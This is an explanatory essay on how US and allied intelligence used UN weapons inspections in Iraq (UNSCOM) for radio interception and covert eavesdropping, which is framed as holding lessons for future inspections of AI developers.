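# Espionage by weapons inspectors: the UNSCOM intelligence controversy and its lessons for AI inspections

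## What UNSCOM was and why it needed intelligence

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected Iraq's biological, chemical and missile programmes from 1991 to 1998. The UN Security Council set it up after the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. The United States and other governments supplied the commission with staff, aircraft and intelligence. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence services had also used the inspections as cover for their own spying. Iraq had complained of spying for years. The disclosure helped to end the commission, and the Council replaced it with a new body, UNMOVIC, in December 1999. The same problem arises in any inspection of secret work, including the inspections now proposed for AI developers, because inspectors have to enter places that spies also want to see.

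### Disarmament in exchange for trade

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of the cease-fire on 3 April. Iraq had to accept the destruction or removal of all its chemical and biological weapons and every ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres, along with the laboratories and factories used to develop and make them. It also had to give up any nuclear weapons work. Iraq had fifteen days to declare what it held and where. Inspectors would check the declaration on site and then supervise the destruction.

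Paragraph 22 of the resolution tied disarmament to trade. Since August 1990 the UN had forbidden other countries to buy Iraqi goods, which mainly meant oil. That ban would lapse only when the Council had approved a compensation programme for victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had completed every disarmament step. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who led some of UNSCOM's most contested inspections, later called this rule a trap. Ritter (2000) argued in *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* that it made anything short of complete disarmament count as failure, however little Iraq had left.

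One example is a batch of 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, which Iraq said it had lost. UNSCOM still listed them as a priority in its January 1999 reports, circulated in *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (Türk and van Walsum, 1999). The worry had some basis, because inspectors had found a dozen mustard shells at an old storage site with the agent still at least 94% pure. Ritter answered that a serious chemical attack takes thousands of shells. Iraqi officials often said that inspectors would always ask for more and that the inspections served to prolong the sanctions.

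The UN Security Council gave UNSCOM the biological, chemical and missile programmes and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) the nuclear one. UNSCOM also chose the undeclared sites that the IAEA would inspect, an arrangement the Council confirmed in Resolution 715 that October. A government with a tip about a hidden site of any kind therefore had reason to bring it to UNSCOM.

### What inspectors could do in Iraq

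Resolution 687 did not state the inspectors' rights on the ground, and UN officials set them out in a letter of 6 May 1991. In *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, former UNSCOM inspector Tucker (1996) writes that Iraq at first rejected the terms as an infringement of its sovereignty, then accepted them under heavy pressure from the Security Council.

The exchange of letters, printed in the *Juridical Yearbook* (United Nations, 1991), allowed inspectors to travel anywhere in Iraq without notice and enter any site, above or below ground. They could copy records, hold interviews, photograph from the ground or the air, and take samples out of the country. They could also install monitoring equipment and communicate without restriction by radio and satellite. Iraq had to provide premises that only UNSCOM's chairman controlled.

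An intelligence officer would want most of these rights too, because they allow foreigners to place recording equipment inside a country, fly over it with cameras and send the results abroad over private links. The letters limited photography and the copying of records to matters relevant to the commission's work, but UNSCOM held, with the Council's backing, that it, not Iraq, decided what was relevant.

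### A staff on loan

Rolf Ekéus, a Swedish diplomat, ran UNSCOM as Executive Chairman until mid-1997. Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat, succeeded him and served until June 1999. Charles Duelfer, the American deputy chairman, led the commission for its last months.

Most of the people under them were on secondment, lent by governments that usually went on paying their salaries. UNSCOM paid for travel and daily expenses. In the reports that Türk and van Walsum circulated, UNSCOM put its long-term staff at a little over 200 and its short-term visiting experts at about 700 a year. Experts on loan to the Baghdad office typically stayed three to six months. By the United Nations' count, more than a thousand people from over 40 countries had served on inspection teams by the end of 1999.

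A shortage of money was one reason for this arrangement. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by UNSCOM's successor UNMOVIC, reports that Ekéus began without an approved budget or any staff posts except short-term ones. He spent much of his time asking governments for help. Donations and frozen Iraqi assets funded the commission until late 1996, when Iraqi oil sales began to fund it. It spent roughly $25–30 million a year in cash, and governments lent it aircraft, equipment and experts that the United Nations valued at about twice that.

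The other reason was expertise. Very few states have people who have produced chemical or biological agents in bulk and put them into weapons, and those states also tend to have capable intelligence services. Many inspectors came from national defence laboratories, and Tucker notes that many of UNSCOM's people had military or intelligence backgrounds. Hansard's *HC Deb 11 November 1997 vol 300 c500W* (1997) records a minister telling the British parliament that the British contingent in Baghdad then had 11 people and that UNSCOM had requested their particular skills.

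UNSCOM told its inspectors to take no instructions from any government. Tucker believed that national interests still influenced the thinking of many of them, if only unconsciously. UNMOVIC concluded that staff on loan give the appearance of being loyal first to their own governments, however good they are. But a secondment or a past career in intelligence does not show that a particular inspector spied.

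### Where to look

UNSCOM's inspectors had the right to go anywhere, but they needed intelligence to know where to look, and UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own. UN officials avoided the word "intelligence" and wrote "information" instead, as Jacobs notes in *UNSCOM*. By June 1992 the early leads were running out. A UN official told The Washington Post that he would send a team every week if he could, but "I don't know where to tell them to go" (*Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack*, 1992).

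Governments filled the gap, reluctantly at first because they feared for their sources. They showed UNSCOM satellite photographs, drawings made from them, and reports from defectors. Only the chairman's office and chief inspectors could see the photographs, and UNSCOM's analysts could not keep them. To partly make up for these limits, the United States lent UNSCOM a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, which flew over Iraq from the late summer of 1991. UNSCOM received the developed film for its own use, but it told the US government which places it wanted photographed, so the government learned what interested the inspectors each time it helped them.

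An Information Assessment Unit in New York stored the U-2 pictures and compared them with inspection reports, defectors' accounts and sales records from companies that had supplied Iraq. The unit began as little more than a secure filing office, but by 1996, Tucker reports, it was choosing most of the suspect sites for surprise inspections. It still depended on information that others sent. UNSCOM wrote in 1999 that it could not have understood Iraq's banned programmes as well as it did without information from outside the country.

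A chase in June 1991 shows how inspectors used outside intelligence. American analysts could not explain the large saucer-shaped objects they had seen in pictures of Iraq until a human source helped identify them as parts of calutrons, which use powerful electromagnets to enrich uranium. When an IAEA team went looking for the equipment, Iraqi crews loaded it onto trucks and drove it to a barracks at Abu Ghraib. Guards kept the inspectors out until the trucks had gone. UNSCOM's headquarters then used American satellite intelligence to trace the trucks to a military site at Fallujah, and told the team over a secure link. The inspectors arrived as the trucks were leaving, followed them and took photographs while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads.

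### What Iraq hid, and Kamel's defection

Hiding the calutrons was part of a wider policy. In the spring of 1991 a committee of senior Iraqi officials decided to hand over only some of the banned weapons. According to *Deception Activities*, the Federation of American Scientists' digest of UNSCOM reports, Iraq kept back two thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons.

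After the June chase the committee changed course and ordered the secret destruction of much of this material. Iraq admitted the destruction only in March 1992 and said that nobody had kept records. This did lasting damage to verification, because even a truthful Iraqi account of what had been destroyed now lacked proof, and some equipment had escaped destruction. Iraqi officials also developed a habit that Tucker calls "cheat and retreat". They denied a programme until inspectors produced evidence, then admitted only what the evidence showed and declared the account complete.

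Suppliers told UNSCOM that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, in 1988 alone. Inspectors could find only 22 tons. Iraqi officials said the rest had gone to clinics for medical tests, but Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Faced with this discrepancy, Iraq admitted on 1 July 1995 that it had run an offensive biological programme, but still denied that it had made weapons.

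Five weeks later, on 8 August 1995, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel, fled to Jordan. He had run the organisation that developed the banned weapons. On 20 August Iraqi officials invited Ekéus to a chicken farm at Haidar that they said belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house his team found boxes holding more than half a million pages of weapons documents, most of them nuclear, along with microfiche, videotapes and components. Iraq now admitted that it had filled weapons with biological agents and deployed them.

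In June 1995, according to FAS, UNSCOM was considering whether to close its investigations of Iraq's missile and chemical programmes and move on to routine monitoring. That would have been a serious mistake. After August it had to withdraw favourable findings it had already given the Council, because it had mostly taken Iraq's declarations at face value.

### The concealment mechanism

Iraq blamed Kamel alone for the hidden papers. Aerial pictures were evidence against this, showing nothing stored at the farm before he left and a good deal of activity the day after, including the delivery of containers. UNSCOM concluded that state bodies had gathered the documents from several places, sorted them and held some back. It applied the term "concealment mechanism" to the organisations and methods it believed Iraq used to hide banned items, documents and activities. From 1996 it inspected those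 organisations directly.

According to UNSCOM, a small committee under the president's secretary, Abed Hamid Mahmoud, made the main decisions. The Special Security Organization directed much of the hiding and watched the inspectors. The Special Republican Guard, an elite military force, provided trucks and men. One of its majors, Izzadine al-Majid, hid missile-making equipment at a villa from July 1991 until March 1992. The Mukhabarat, Iraq's general intelligence service, bought equipment abroad through front companies, and in 1995 UNSCOM found it importing missile gyroscopes.

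The evidence for organised concealment up to 1995 is strong, since Iraq admitted much of it and the farm documents confirmed it. For later years UNSCOM relied mostly on defectors' reports and signs such as missing files, purged computers and convoys that left as inspectors approached. In March 1997 a team visited 17 sites looking for the concealment mechanism and found nothing banned.

Some of that behaviour may have had another explanation, because the same organisations protected Saddam Hussein. Inspectors once exposed a biological unit inside the Special Security Organization, but according to Ritter it tested the food of the president and other senior officials. UNMOVIC later judged that chemical weapons production had ended in 1991 and that the inspections had deterred Iraq from resuming banned work. UNSCOM was right that Iraq had deceived it, but its suspicion that large stocks might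 remain was much less well founded.

### Three things called spying

UNSCOM studied the people around the Iraqi president because it was looking for the concealment mechanism. This work made the charge of spying harder to answer. The word "spying" covers three different activities.

Governments gave the inspectors intelligence, including U-2 photographs and defectors' reports. The Security Council knew about this and had told member states to supply information.

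Inspectors also gathered intelligence themselves. They interviewed scientists, copied files and tracked convoys, and in later years they intercepted Iraqi radio traffic. Iraq could object to these methods, but the inspectors used them to carry out their disarmament mandate.

The most serious charge is that a government used the inspectors as cover to gather intelligence for purposes other than inspection. In March 1999, The Washington Post reported that US intelligence services had placed agents and equipment in the inspection teams for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge (quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy). The newspaper cited US government employees and classified documents.

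A single recording can serve more than one of these purposes. Radio traffic of the Special Republican Guard might show where a truckload of documents was going and also where Iraq's president would spend the night, but only the first was within UNSCOM's mandate. We can't tell whether such a recording was used for inspection or espionage without knowing who received it, what they did with it, and whether UNSCOM had agreed.

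## How UNSCOM's radio interception passed into American hands

From 1996, UNSCOM recorded the radio traffic of the Iraqi forces guarding Saddam Hussein, at first with commercially available scanners. In 1998 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, replaced the scanners with automatic equipment that sent the signals to NSA headquarters. American officials confirmed this in January 1999. The people involved disagreed about the operation's purpose and whether the United States had taken it away from UNSCOM.

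UNSCOM had by then spent years trading information with governments, and the interception grew out of that trade.

### Photographs, and what the lenders learned

The United States lent UNSCOM a U-2, which flew from Taif in Saudi Arabia. Ritter described the routine to the oral historian James Sutterlin in *Scott Ritter* (1998). UNSCOM sent a list of places to the State Department, which passed it to the Defense Department. The Air Force grouped the places into flights and sent the film to Washington, where American analysts studied it before UNSCOM saw any of it. UNSCOM received prints and a written report, and in later years the rolls of film as well. The US government paid for all of it.

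Ekéus disliked the press calling the U-2 a spy plane. In the Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (2000), he pointed out that its American pilot was formally under UNSCOM's command. UNSCOM told Iraq two days ahead when and where the plane would cross the border, though not what it would photograph. If Iraq refused to acknowledge the notice, the US government would let the plane fly only with fighter patrols protecting it, so Ekéus had to choose between a show of American force and cancelling the flight.

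The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia also ran an office in Bahrain called Gateway. Intelligence officers there briefed inspection teams on their way into Iraq and helped debrief them afterwards. Analysts in the four capitals studied the inspectors' answers and sent the results to UNSCOM. At first the Americans showed satellite pictures only to other Americans. Ritter said they dropped this restriction after UNSCOM threatened to shut Gateway down.

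Ekéus tried to regulate this exchange. Every expert signed a contract to report to him alone, and governments had to ask him for inspection reports. Before sharing a report, he removed sensitive details, such as the names of foreign companies that had sold to Iraq.

By 1995 UNSCOM wanted better analysis than the Americans were giving it. American analysts studied fixed buildings, while the inspectors were looking for things that Iraqis kept moving in trucks. Israeli military intelligence was good at finding moving targets, and in October 1994 Ritter had flown to Israel with a Russian and a German colleague to ask for help. Ekéus was wary, and Ritter remembered him saying, "If this gets out, we're dead." From July 1995 Ritter took rolls of U-2 film to Israel. He said in an interview for Frontline's *What UNSCOM Achieved* that the US government had approved every request in writing.

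Israeli analysts added what they knew from other sources, such as who worked in a building or what cargo had gone into it. In return they saw American pictures of Iraq, as the Washington Post reporter Barton Gellman explained in Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999). According to Ritter, some American officials strongly opposed the arrangement because the United States no longer controlled what UNSCOM knew.

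To trace a truckload of documents, Ritter had to learn how the Special Republican Guard normally worked, and he went over his findings with experts in Israel, the United States and Britain. He told Sutterlin it would be "extremely naive" to think those governments got nothing of value. Ekéus had authorised the contacts, so UNSCOM knowingly let these governments benefit in return for skills it lacked.

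### The same radios for weapons and bodyguards

The U-2 flew only once or twice a week, and photographs could not show where a convoy would go next. Iraqi officials followed each inspection team and radioed its turns to the crews moving material. Ekéus also knew that Iraq was eavesdropping on the inspectors, and decided to listen to the Iraqis in return.

Thomas Lippman and Barton Gellman reported in the Washington Post on 8 January 1999 that the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization used the same encrypted radio frequencies when hiding weapons material and when protecting Saddam Hussein. *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, a message Per Klevnas sent to a mailing list on Iraq sanctions, reproduces the report.

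A receiver tuned to such a frequency picks up everything on it, and nobody could tell a message about weapons from one about the president until someone had decoded and translated both. Weapons concealment and presidential security also overlapped at the top of the system. Abed Hamid Mahmoud, the presidential secretary who directed the concealment, was one of only three people who knew where Saddam Hussein spent the night, Ritter told Lynch (1999) in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, a report for The Boston Globe.

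People with very different interests agreed that the work of hiding Iraq's weapons overlapped with the work of protecting Saddam Hussein. Butler told Frontline that the units that whisked weapons away from his inspectors were "the same guys who protect the president". Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist and defector, said that anyone who spied on the Special Security Organization to find weapons would get extra information. Ekéus said that early in 1997 he had briefed members of the Security Council on the overlap and the possibility that a search for weapons would also help someone track Saddam.

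So UNSCOM could not avoid recording information about the president's protection. It could try to control who kept and read the recordings, but over the next two years it lost most of that control.

### Scanners in backpacks, 1996–1997

Ritter made his proposal on a trip to Israel in 1995, when he asked Israeli intelligence for recorders and commercial scanners, which search across all radio frequencies. Ekéus approved what he called "special collection missions" the following year. The press disagreed about who supplied the equipment. TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999) named Israel, and Lynch named the United States.

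Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq in backpacks and soon worked out which frequencies the security forces used. They recorded radio traffic from the two guard organisations, a presidential office, and the National Monitoring Directorate, the Iraqi body that dealt with UNSCOM.

The recordings were then carried out of Iraq by hand. Analysts in Britain and in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, decoded and translated them, and at some point the NSA did so too. The process was so slow that when messages warned weapons sites of an approaching team or ordered staff to hide things, inspectors read them long after the trucks had gone. The delay was especially harmful because Iraq changed its concealment arrangements every 30 days, according to an account published by The Washington Institute. Lynch reported that inspectors could listen to Iraqi radios and mobile phones from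 their Baghdad headquarters, but the officials who spoke to Lippman and Gellman denied that inspectors ever had Iraqi communications in real time. Both accounts could be right if inspectors heard the signals live but had to wait for the decoding.

The recordings were more useful for working out patterns. In an operation called Shake the Tree, Ritter's teams arrived at a site without warning and watched how the Iraqis reacted. A U-2 photographed the area while inspectors noted number plates and the moment when an official picked up a radio. If an official somewhere else answered at the same moment, the team inferred that the two were talking and tried to find out why. Sometimes Ritter chose a site where he expected to find nothing, so that he had an ordinary reaction to compare with the others.

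At this stage the inspectors decided where to take the scanners and which radios to record, but they depended on foreign governments for everything after that. Israel gave them complete transcripts, while the United States shared less from the beginning. In September 1996 Ekéus handed John Deutch, the director of the CIA, a memo that Gellman quoted in *UNSCOM colluded with US*. Ekéus wrote that UNSCOM had carried out three special collection missions since January and had been "denied access to the data".

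The memo is strong evidence because Ekéus wrote it at the time, to a reader who could check it. According to the memo, the Americans were withholding results about eighteen months before the NSA installed its own equipment. Ekéus objected that UNSCOM did not get the results. He did not object to American agencies having the recordings, since he had agreed to their help.

Ritter told Lynch that if his team found anything about Saddam Hussein's personal safety, "we would dump it". But UNSCOM could dump only its own copies. Israel, Britain and the United States also had recordings, and their analysts had to read a message before they knew what it was about.

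### The NSA takes over, 1998

By the end of 1997 Butler and his colleagues thought the backpacks had become too dangerous, according to TIME. That September Iraqi guards had pointed loaded weapons at one of Ritter's convoys near the presidential offices in Baghdad, and if they had searched a team carrying scanners, they would have found proof of eavesdropping. The British complained that they had gone through thousands of hours of Arabic conversation and found 99% of it useless.

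In March 1998 the United States installed radio receivers that nobody had to carry. American technicians had built them into ordinary-looking objects. The receivers monitored only the frequencies that interested the NSA and relayed the intercepted signals to a satellite link in a nearby country. From there the signals went to NSA headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, where computers searched the conversations for key words.

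TIME reported that officers of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, entered Baghdad as UNSCOM staff to install the devices. The New York Times described a single CIA spy, and The Wall Street Journal described one NSA device. Vest and Madsen (1999) listed these contradictions in a Village Voice article, *A Most Unusual Collection Agency*. They suspected a joint CIA–NSA unit that specialises in close-range eavesdropping, but had no direct evidence that the unit was in Baghdad.

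Ritter gave another reason for the change. He told Lynch that in March 1998 the United States pressed Britain and Israel to stop supporting UNSCOM's operation, then took it over in April with Butler's approval. He also described similar pressure from the previous autumn, when UNSCOM and British intelligence were following an Iraqi attempt to buy missile guidance equipment in Romania. By his account, American officials told the British to stop working with him because only the CIA could run an intelligence relationship with an American citizen, and the British refused.

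Ritter is our only source for the Romanian episode. But the safety argument explains only part of what happened in 1998. Automatic receivers protected inspectors from a search, but the United States could have installed them and still sent the recordings to Israel and Britain for decoding.

Ritter also told Vest and Madsen that a new rule allowed only foreigners with American security clearances to operate the equipment. He said the British withdrew their people when the Americans would not explain how they would use the data. UNSCOM then asked Australia for a specialist, who arrived in Baghdad in July. In early August the specialist took Ritter aside and said he was collecting a very large volume of material but getting no feedback on its quality. In his experience, this looked like a massive intelligence operation that went beyond UNSCOM's job.

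We know of the Australian's complaint only from Ritter, and it is hard to reconcile with TIME's description of equipment that ran unattended. The two accounts may describe different times, since Ritter said the system was largely automatic only by July.

The table compares who controlled each stage of the photography and of the two forms of interception.

| | U-2 photographs | Scanners, 1996–1997 | Automatic equipment, 1998 |
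|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the targets | UNSCOM | UNSCOM's inspectors | NSA |
| Held the raw material | US government; later UNSCOM too | Israel, Britain and the United States, once inspectors had delivered it | NSA |
| Decoded or analysed it | American analysts; later UNSCOM's own and Israel's | Israel, Britain and the United States | NSA |
| Decided what UNSCOM saw | US government, until UNSCOM received the film | Each decoding government | US government |

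### What UNSCOM could no longer check

Israel had given UNSCOM full transcripts, but the NSA gave it "tear line" transcripts. American agencies write some secret reports with the full text above a line and a shorter version below it that leaves out whatever would reveal the source or the method. An official can tear off the lower part and give it to someone without clearance. UNSCOM received the equivalent of that lower part.

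An intelligence agency may withhold parts of a transcript simply because a complete one would show how well it can break codes. Some UNSCOM officials believed that the NSA also delayed the transcripts to avoid revealing how good the system was.

The United States also limited access to the material to Butler and his American deputy, Duelfer. This excluded Ritter, who ran the investigation of the concealment mechanism. American officials said they excluded him because he had married a Russian and because the Justice Department was looking into whether he had improperly passed classified information to Israel. They feared that Saddam Hussein would use that inquiry as propaganda against UNSCOM. Ritter answered that his bosses and the US government had approved everything he did with Israel.

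Under the rule, an NSA analyst acting in good faith could still discard an important message. The analyst at Fort Meade who now decided which messages were relevant to the inspections had never taken part in one. Ritter had told Sutterlin that UNSCOM's experts often saw meaning in information that outsiders thought worthless. He gave the example of an Iraqi defector, Wafiq Samarai. The government holding Samarai had questioned him for years and said it was getting nothing, but Ritter asked different questions and left with a folder full of information.

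US officials insisted that they passed on everything relevant to UNSCOM's work. The report that Klevnas reproduced concluded that UNSCOM had no way of knowing whether this was true, because the United States alone controlled the flow of data. When inspectors carried the recordings themselves, they knew what they had handed over and could ask for it back, as Ekéus did in 1996. The 1998 equipment sent its signals out of the country, bypassing UNSCOM, so Butler couldn't compare what he received with the original.

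At one point UNSCOM officials were so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit Fort Meade and inspect the raw material. This was of some use, but visitors could hardly work through months of coded Arabic traffic, and they had no independent record they could use to check whether they were seeing all of it.

### Ritter's resignation

Ritter had planned a surprise inspection of the Ba'ath party headquarters in Baghdad, where he believed he would find hidden material. Butler postponed it after Iraq objected, and Ritter resigned in August 1998. On 3 September he told a US Senate committee that the Security Council and the United States were failing to enforce the disarmament resolutions. He also accused the United States of cutting off intelligence that UNSCOM needed, but American officials replied that they had cut off Ritter but not the rest of UNSCOM.

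Ritter later told Lynch that the Americans had not briefed UNSCOM on the new intercepts even once before he left. His account is good evidence that his own investigators got nothing, but weaker evidence about UNSCOM as a whole, because the Americans had restricted the material to Butler and Duelfer, and Ritter could not know everything those two had seen.

Ritter told Frontline that he had meant to keep the intelligence operations secret. He said he changed his mind when officials leaked news of the FBI's espionage investigation and he felt he had to defend himself. Former colleagues were dismayed. David Kay, who had led the 1991 search for the calutrons, said he didn't think events had happened the way Ritter described. Ritter had a reputation to protect and a grievance against the officials he accused, so his claims are most credible where someone else confirmed them.

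### What each side said

American officials confirmed a good deal, but only after others had published it. On 6 January 1999 Gellman reported that Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, had what he regarded as convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped the United States eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. This report was weak evidence on its own, because Gellman's sources were mostly unnamed confidants of Annan, and some advisers admitted that Annan was trying to push Butler into resigning. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that Annan's spokesman said the same day that he had no evidence of any kind. Lynch's article drew on American as well as UN sources, and it named Ritter as a source.

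Until 7 January, US officials denied using intelligence from UNSCOM's work for American purposes. By the next day they were describing the operation themselves. The Post had known many of the details for months but had withheld them at the government's request. When officials admit something they have recently denied, the admission is usually reliable, and this one covered the main facts: the scanners, the American takeover in 1998, and the information that the United States kept for itself. UNSCOM had known that this operation existed, but not that Americans had hidden antennas in its camera network, as the Arms Control Association noted in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

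The official American position was that the extra intelligence was a by-product. James Rubin, the State Department spokesman, said that, as far as he knew, the United States had never joined UNSCOM staff in gathering intelligence "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". This carefully worded statement did not rule out that the operation had produced such information. Officials soon conceded that the United States had kept material that might help to destabilise Saddam Hussein, though they said it had been of little use. Discussing what to do on hearing something interesting, one of them asked TIME, "are we supposed to put our fingers in our ears?"

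For 1996 and 1997 the by-product argument is fairly convincing, because inspectors chose the targets and the shared frequencies made it unavoidable to collect extra information. It is less convincing for 1998, when the NSA chose which frequencies to follow and alone kept the results. But the same frequencies carried messages about hiding weapons, so the choice of frequency does not prove what the NSA was looking for.

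A better test would be what happened to the equipment in December 1998, when UNSCOM left Iraq just before the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days in Operation Desert Fox. If the monitoring continued after that, it was no longer helping any inspection. TIME reported that the inspectors had carried the devices out in their baggage, but Lynch's sources believed that the operation was continuing, and Lippman and Gellman also saw signs that it was.

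Ritter believed the Americans used his team's findings to choose targets in Desert Fox. Bombs hit the sleeping quarters of a commander and of presidential bodyguards at a barracks in Tikrit, and he said nobody had known about the barracks before his inspectors went there. Butler doubted Ritter's claim because the Pentagon had many other sources. Officials told TIME that the radio intercepts could have provided details on possible targets, but did not say anyone had used them that way.

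Butler told Lynch it was "completely false" that he had handed an intelligence function to the Americans, and he told Gellman that he had never approved any help that served a government's own purposes. Both statements may reflect his intentions, since he could have accepted the new equipment solely for disarmament. By UN accounts, he also told Annan's aides that he had no knowledge of eavesdropping under cover of the inspections. That denial is harder to accept, because American officials named him as one of the two people at UNSCOM who received the intercepts.

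Ekéus left UNSCOM in mid-1997, so he could speak from experience only about the scanners. In January 1999 he said that UN inspectors, not the United States, had run and controlled the programme. In his 2000 oral history he said that several nationalities had taken part, and that he had made sure the United States was not the lead country because he did not want the operation to be American. He said the later reports fell "under the watch of my successor".

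Two years later Ekeus was more critical, telling Swedish Radio that the United States and other countries had manipulated the inspections for their own ends. The Americans had wanted to know how Iraq's security services were organised and where Saddam Hussein was, according to BBC News' *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'* (2002), which described this as his first public accusation of the kind. The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors* reported that he also said someone had at times created crises that could have formed a basis for military action. An Iraqi letter to the UN, Aldouri's *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq* (2002), dates the interview to 28 July.

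The interview is consistent with what Ekéus had said before. UNSCOM could have run the scanner missions while the governments helping it used the results for their own purposes, and he had warned the Security Council of much the same thing in 1997. But in 2002 he went further than describing the information as a by-product and accused the Americans of seeking it deliberately.

Ekéus had also told the Council in April 1997 that "not much is unknown" about Iraq's remaining banned weapons capabilities, according to Responsible Statecraft's *This diplomat tried to tell us Saddam didn’t have WMD* (2023), an article on his memoir. If he was right, the United States installed its most powerful listening equipment when UNSCOM had relatively little left to find.

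## Collection hidden from UNSCOM: rigged cameras and undercover officers

UNSCOM had agreed to the radio scanners, but on 2 March 1999 The Washington Post reported a separate operation that the commission had neither approved nor known about. According to the newspaper, American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that carried pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to Baghdad, and had used them for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Ritter was also claiming that CIA officers trained for covert action had served on inspection teams. Both charges went further than anything American officials had admitted about the scanners.

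### How the cameras worked

UNSCOM could not keep inspectors in every Iraqi factory all day, so it put cameras in some of them to monitor equipment that had ordinary uses but could also help make banned weapons. If Iraqi engineers reconfigured the equipment, UNSCOM could see the change and send a team.

The first cameras were installed at two rocket test stands, each about 75 kilometres from Baghdad. UNSCOM asked the US State Department for them in April 1993, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, delivered two video systems within two weeks. According to a United Nations report, the cameras soon became part of a wider dispute between Iraq and UNSCOM, which also involved the removal of chemicals and production equipment from sites at Fallujah.

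Livermore's engineers found their first design clumsy and hard to expand. By June 1994 they had a second version in service, which brought the number of monitored facilities to 25. Diplomats set the deadlines, and according to the laboratory's paper, *The development of a monitoring system for use in Iraq* (1996), the rush left no time to consider a wide range of international suppliers. UNSCOM declared its whole monitoring system provisionally operational in a United Nations report later in 1994.

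Reports differ on the size of the remote monitoring system. Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000) lists 30 cameras in seven suspected chemical and biological plants and 23 air samplers at chemical sites. The Christian Science Monitor's *What Can a Defiant Nation Hide From World?* (July 1997) reports more than 300 sites under remote watch, but that figure probably includes places that inspectors only visited.

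At first the cameras ran on batteries and recorded to tape. Gellman told Frontline that someone from UNSCOM had to drive out to each site periodically to change the batteries and collect the tapes. An inspector might therefore see a suspicious movement long after it happened. UNSCOM wanted to watch the pictures live, and the United States offered to build a chain of radio relay towers to carry them to UNSCOM's Baghdad headquarters.

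The Post dated this equipment to 1996. *Lessons from UNSCOM and IAEA regarding remote monitoring and air sampling* (1996), a Sandia National Laboratories paper for a conference that February, describes inspectors in Baghdad viewing pictures in near-real time, so some radio links were already working very early that year. The American relays may have been installed in the first weeks of the year, or they may have extended an older network. Either way, the new arrangement was an improvement for the inspectors, who had good reason to accept it.

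### Antennas in the relays

Microwave links carry telephone calls and data in a narrow beam, usually from one tower to another. Intercepting them works best with an antenna close to the beam, which is hard to place inside a hostile country. UNSCOM's relays gave American intelligence a way to do this because they stood on Iraqi soil and technicians had an innocent reason to visit them.

According to the Post, the technicians who installed and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives, and the antennas they hid in the relays picked up microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders and their infantry and armoured units. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, which summarised the story on the day it appeared, adds that at least two other technicians on loan to run the camera system worked for the CIA. The Post cited documents and unnamed government employees.

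The Arms Control Association distinguished this operation from the scanners because UNSCOM did not know about the antennas and because the antennas were aimed at information unrelated to its mandate. Inspectors had a reason to listen to the security forces that hid weapons, but nobody has offered a comparable reason for recording the orders of ordinary tank units.

The second distinction is less clear than the first. Gellman told Frontline that most of what the Americans learned was unrelated to banned weapons, so some of it may have been related. But if the purpose had been to help the inspectors, the Americans would have had to give them the results, and the Post reported that UNSCOM got no benefit from the operation.

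Nextgov mentions tamper sensors, which could warn UNSCOM if an Iraqi interfered with a camera. They could not detect extra equipment that a supplier had built into a relay before switching it on. To find the antennas, UNSCOM would have needed its own engineers to open the equipment, but it relied on the Americans to maintain it.

### Who admitted what

American officials confirmed much less in March than they had in January, when they eventually confirmed that the security forces' radios had been intercepted. White House and State Department spokesmen declined to discuss the Post's report directly, citing intelligence considerations. One of them, David Leavy, acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence, but insisted that "everything that the United States did was to support UNSCOM". He would not comment on whether this had been hidden from UNSCOM.

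Leavy also said that no intelligence "gathered to support UNSCOM" had been used in efforts to change the Iraqi regime. If the Post was right, the microwave intercepts were not gathered to support UNSCOM, so his denial does not cover them.

Kofi Annan said he had no direct knowledge of American spying and would have preferred everyone working under the UN's name to concentrate on disarmament. Ekéus and Butler also denied knowing of the operation. All three worried that the spying allegation would make future arms control agreements harder to verify.

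Butler did not confirm the story. "I can't know what I don't know," he said in Frontline's interview *Richard Butler*, but he added that if it had happened, it was wrong. On 3 March he told the Council on Foreign Relations in New York that states would hardly trust inspections if they found "someone's sneaking in through the back", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-UK Air Attacks Against Iraq Continue as UN Reviews Policy* (1999). He also asked the Security Council not to discard the whole inspection system because of one flaw.

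Ekéus, who had been in charge when the relays were installed, was blunter than Butler. He told Frontline that whoever ordered the operation had shown "a fatal lack of judgment", without adding "if it happened", as Butler had. But he had no inside knowledge of the operation either, so his anger shows only that he found the report believable.

Ritter came closest to supplying independent support. He told Frontline that he had once come across activity under UNSCOM's auspices in Iraq that looked to him like American intelligence collection, and that he did not think Ekéus knew about it. He took his concerns to Duelfer, the American deputy chairman. By Ritter's account, Duelfer said he couldn't talk about it and advised Ritter to stop looking into it, because Ritter was getting into national security matters and could end up in trouble with the FBI.

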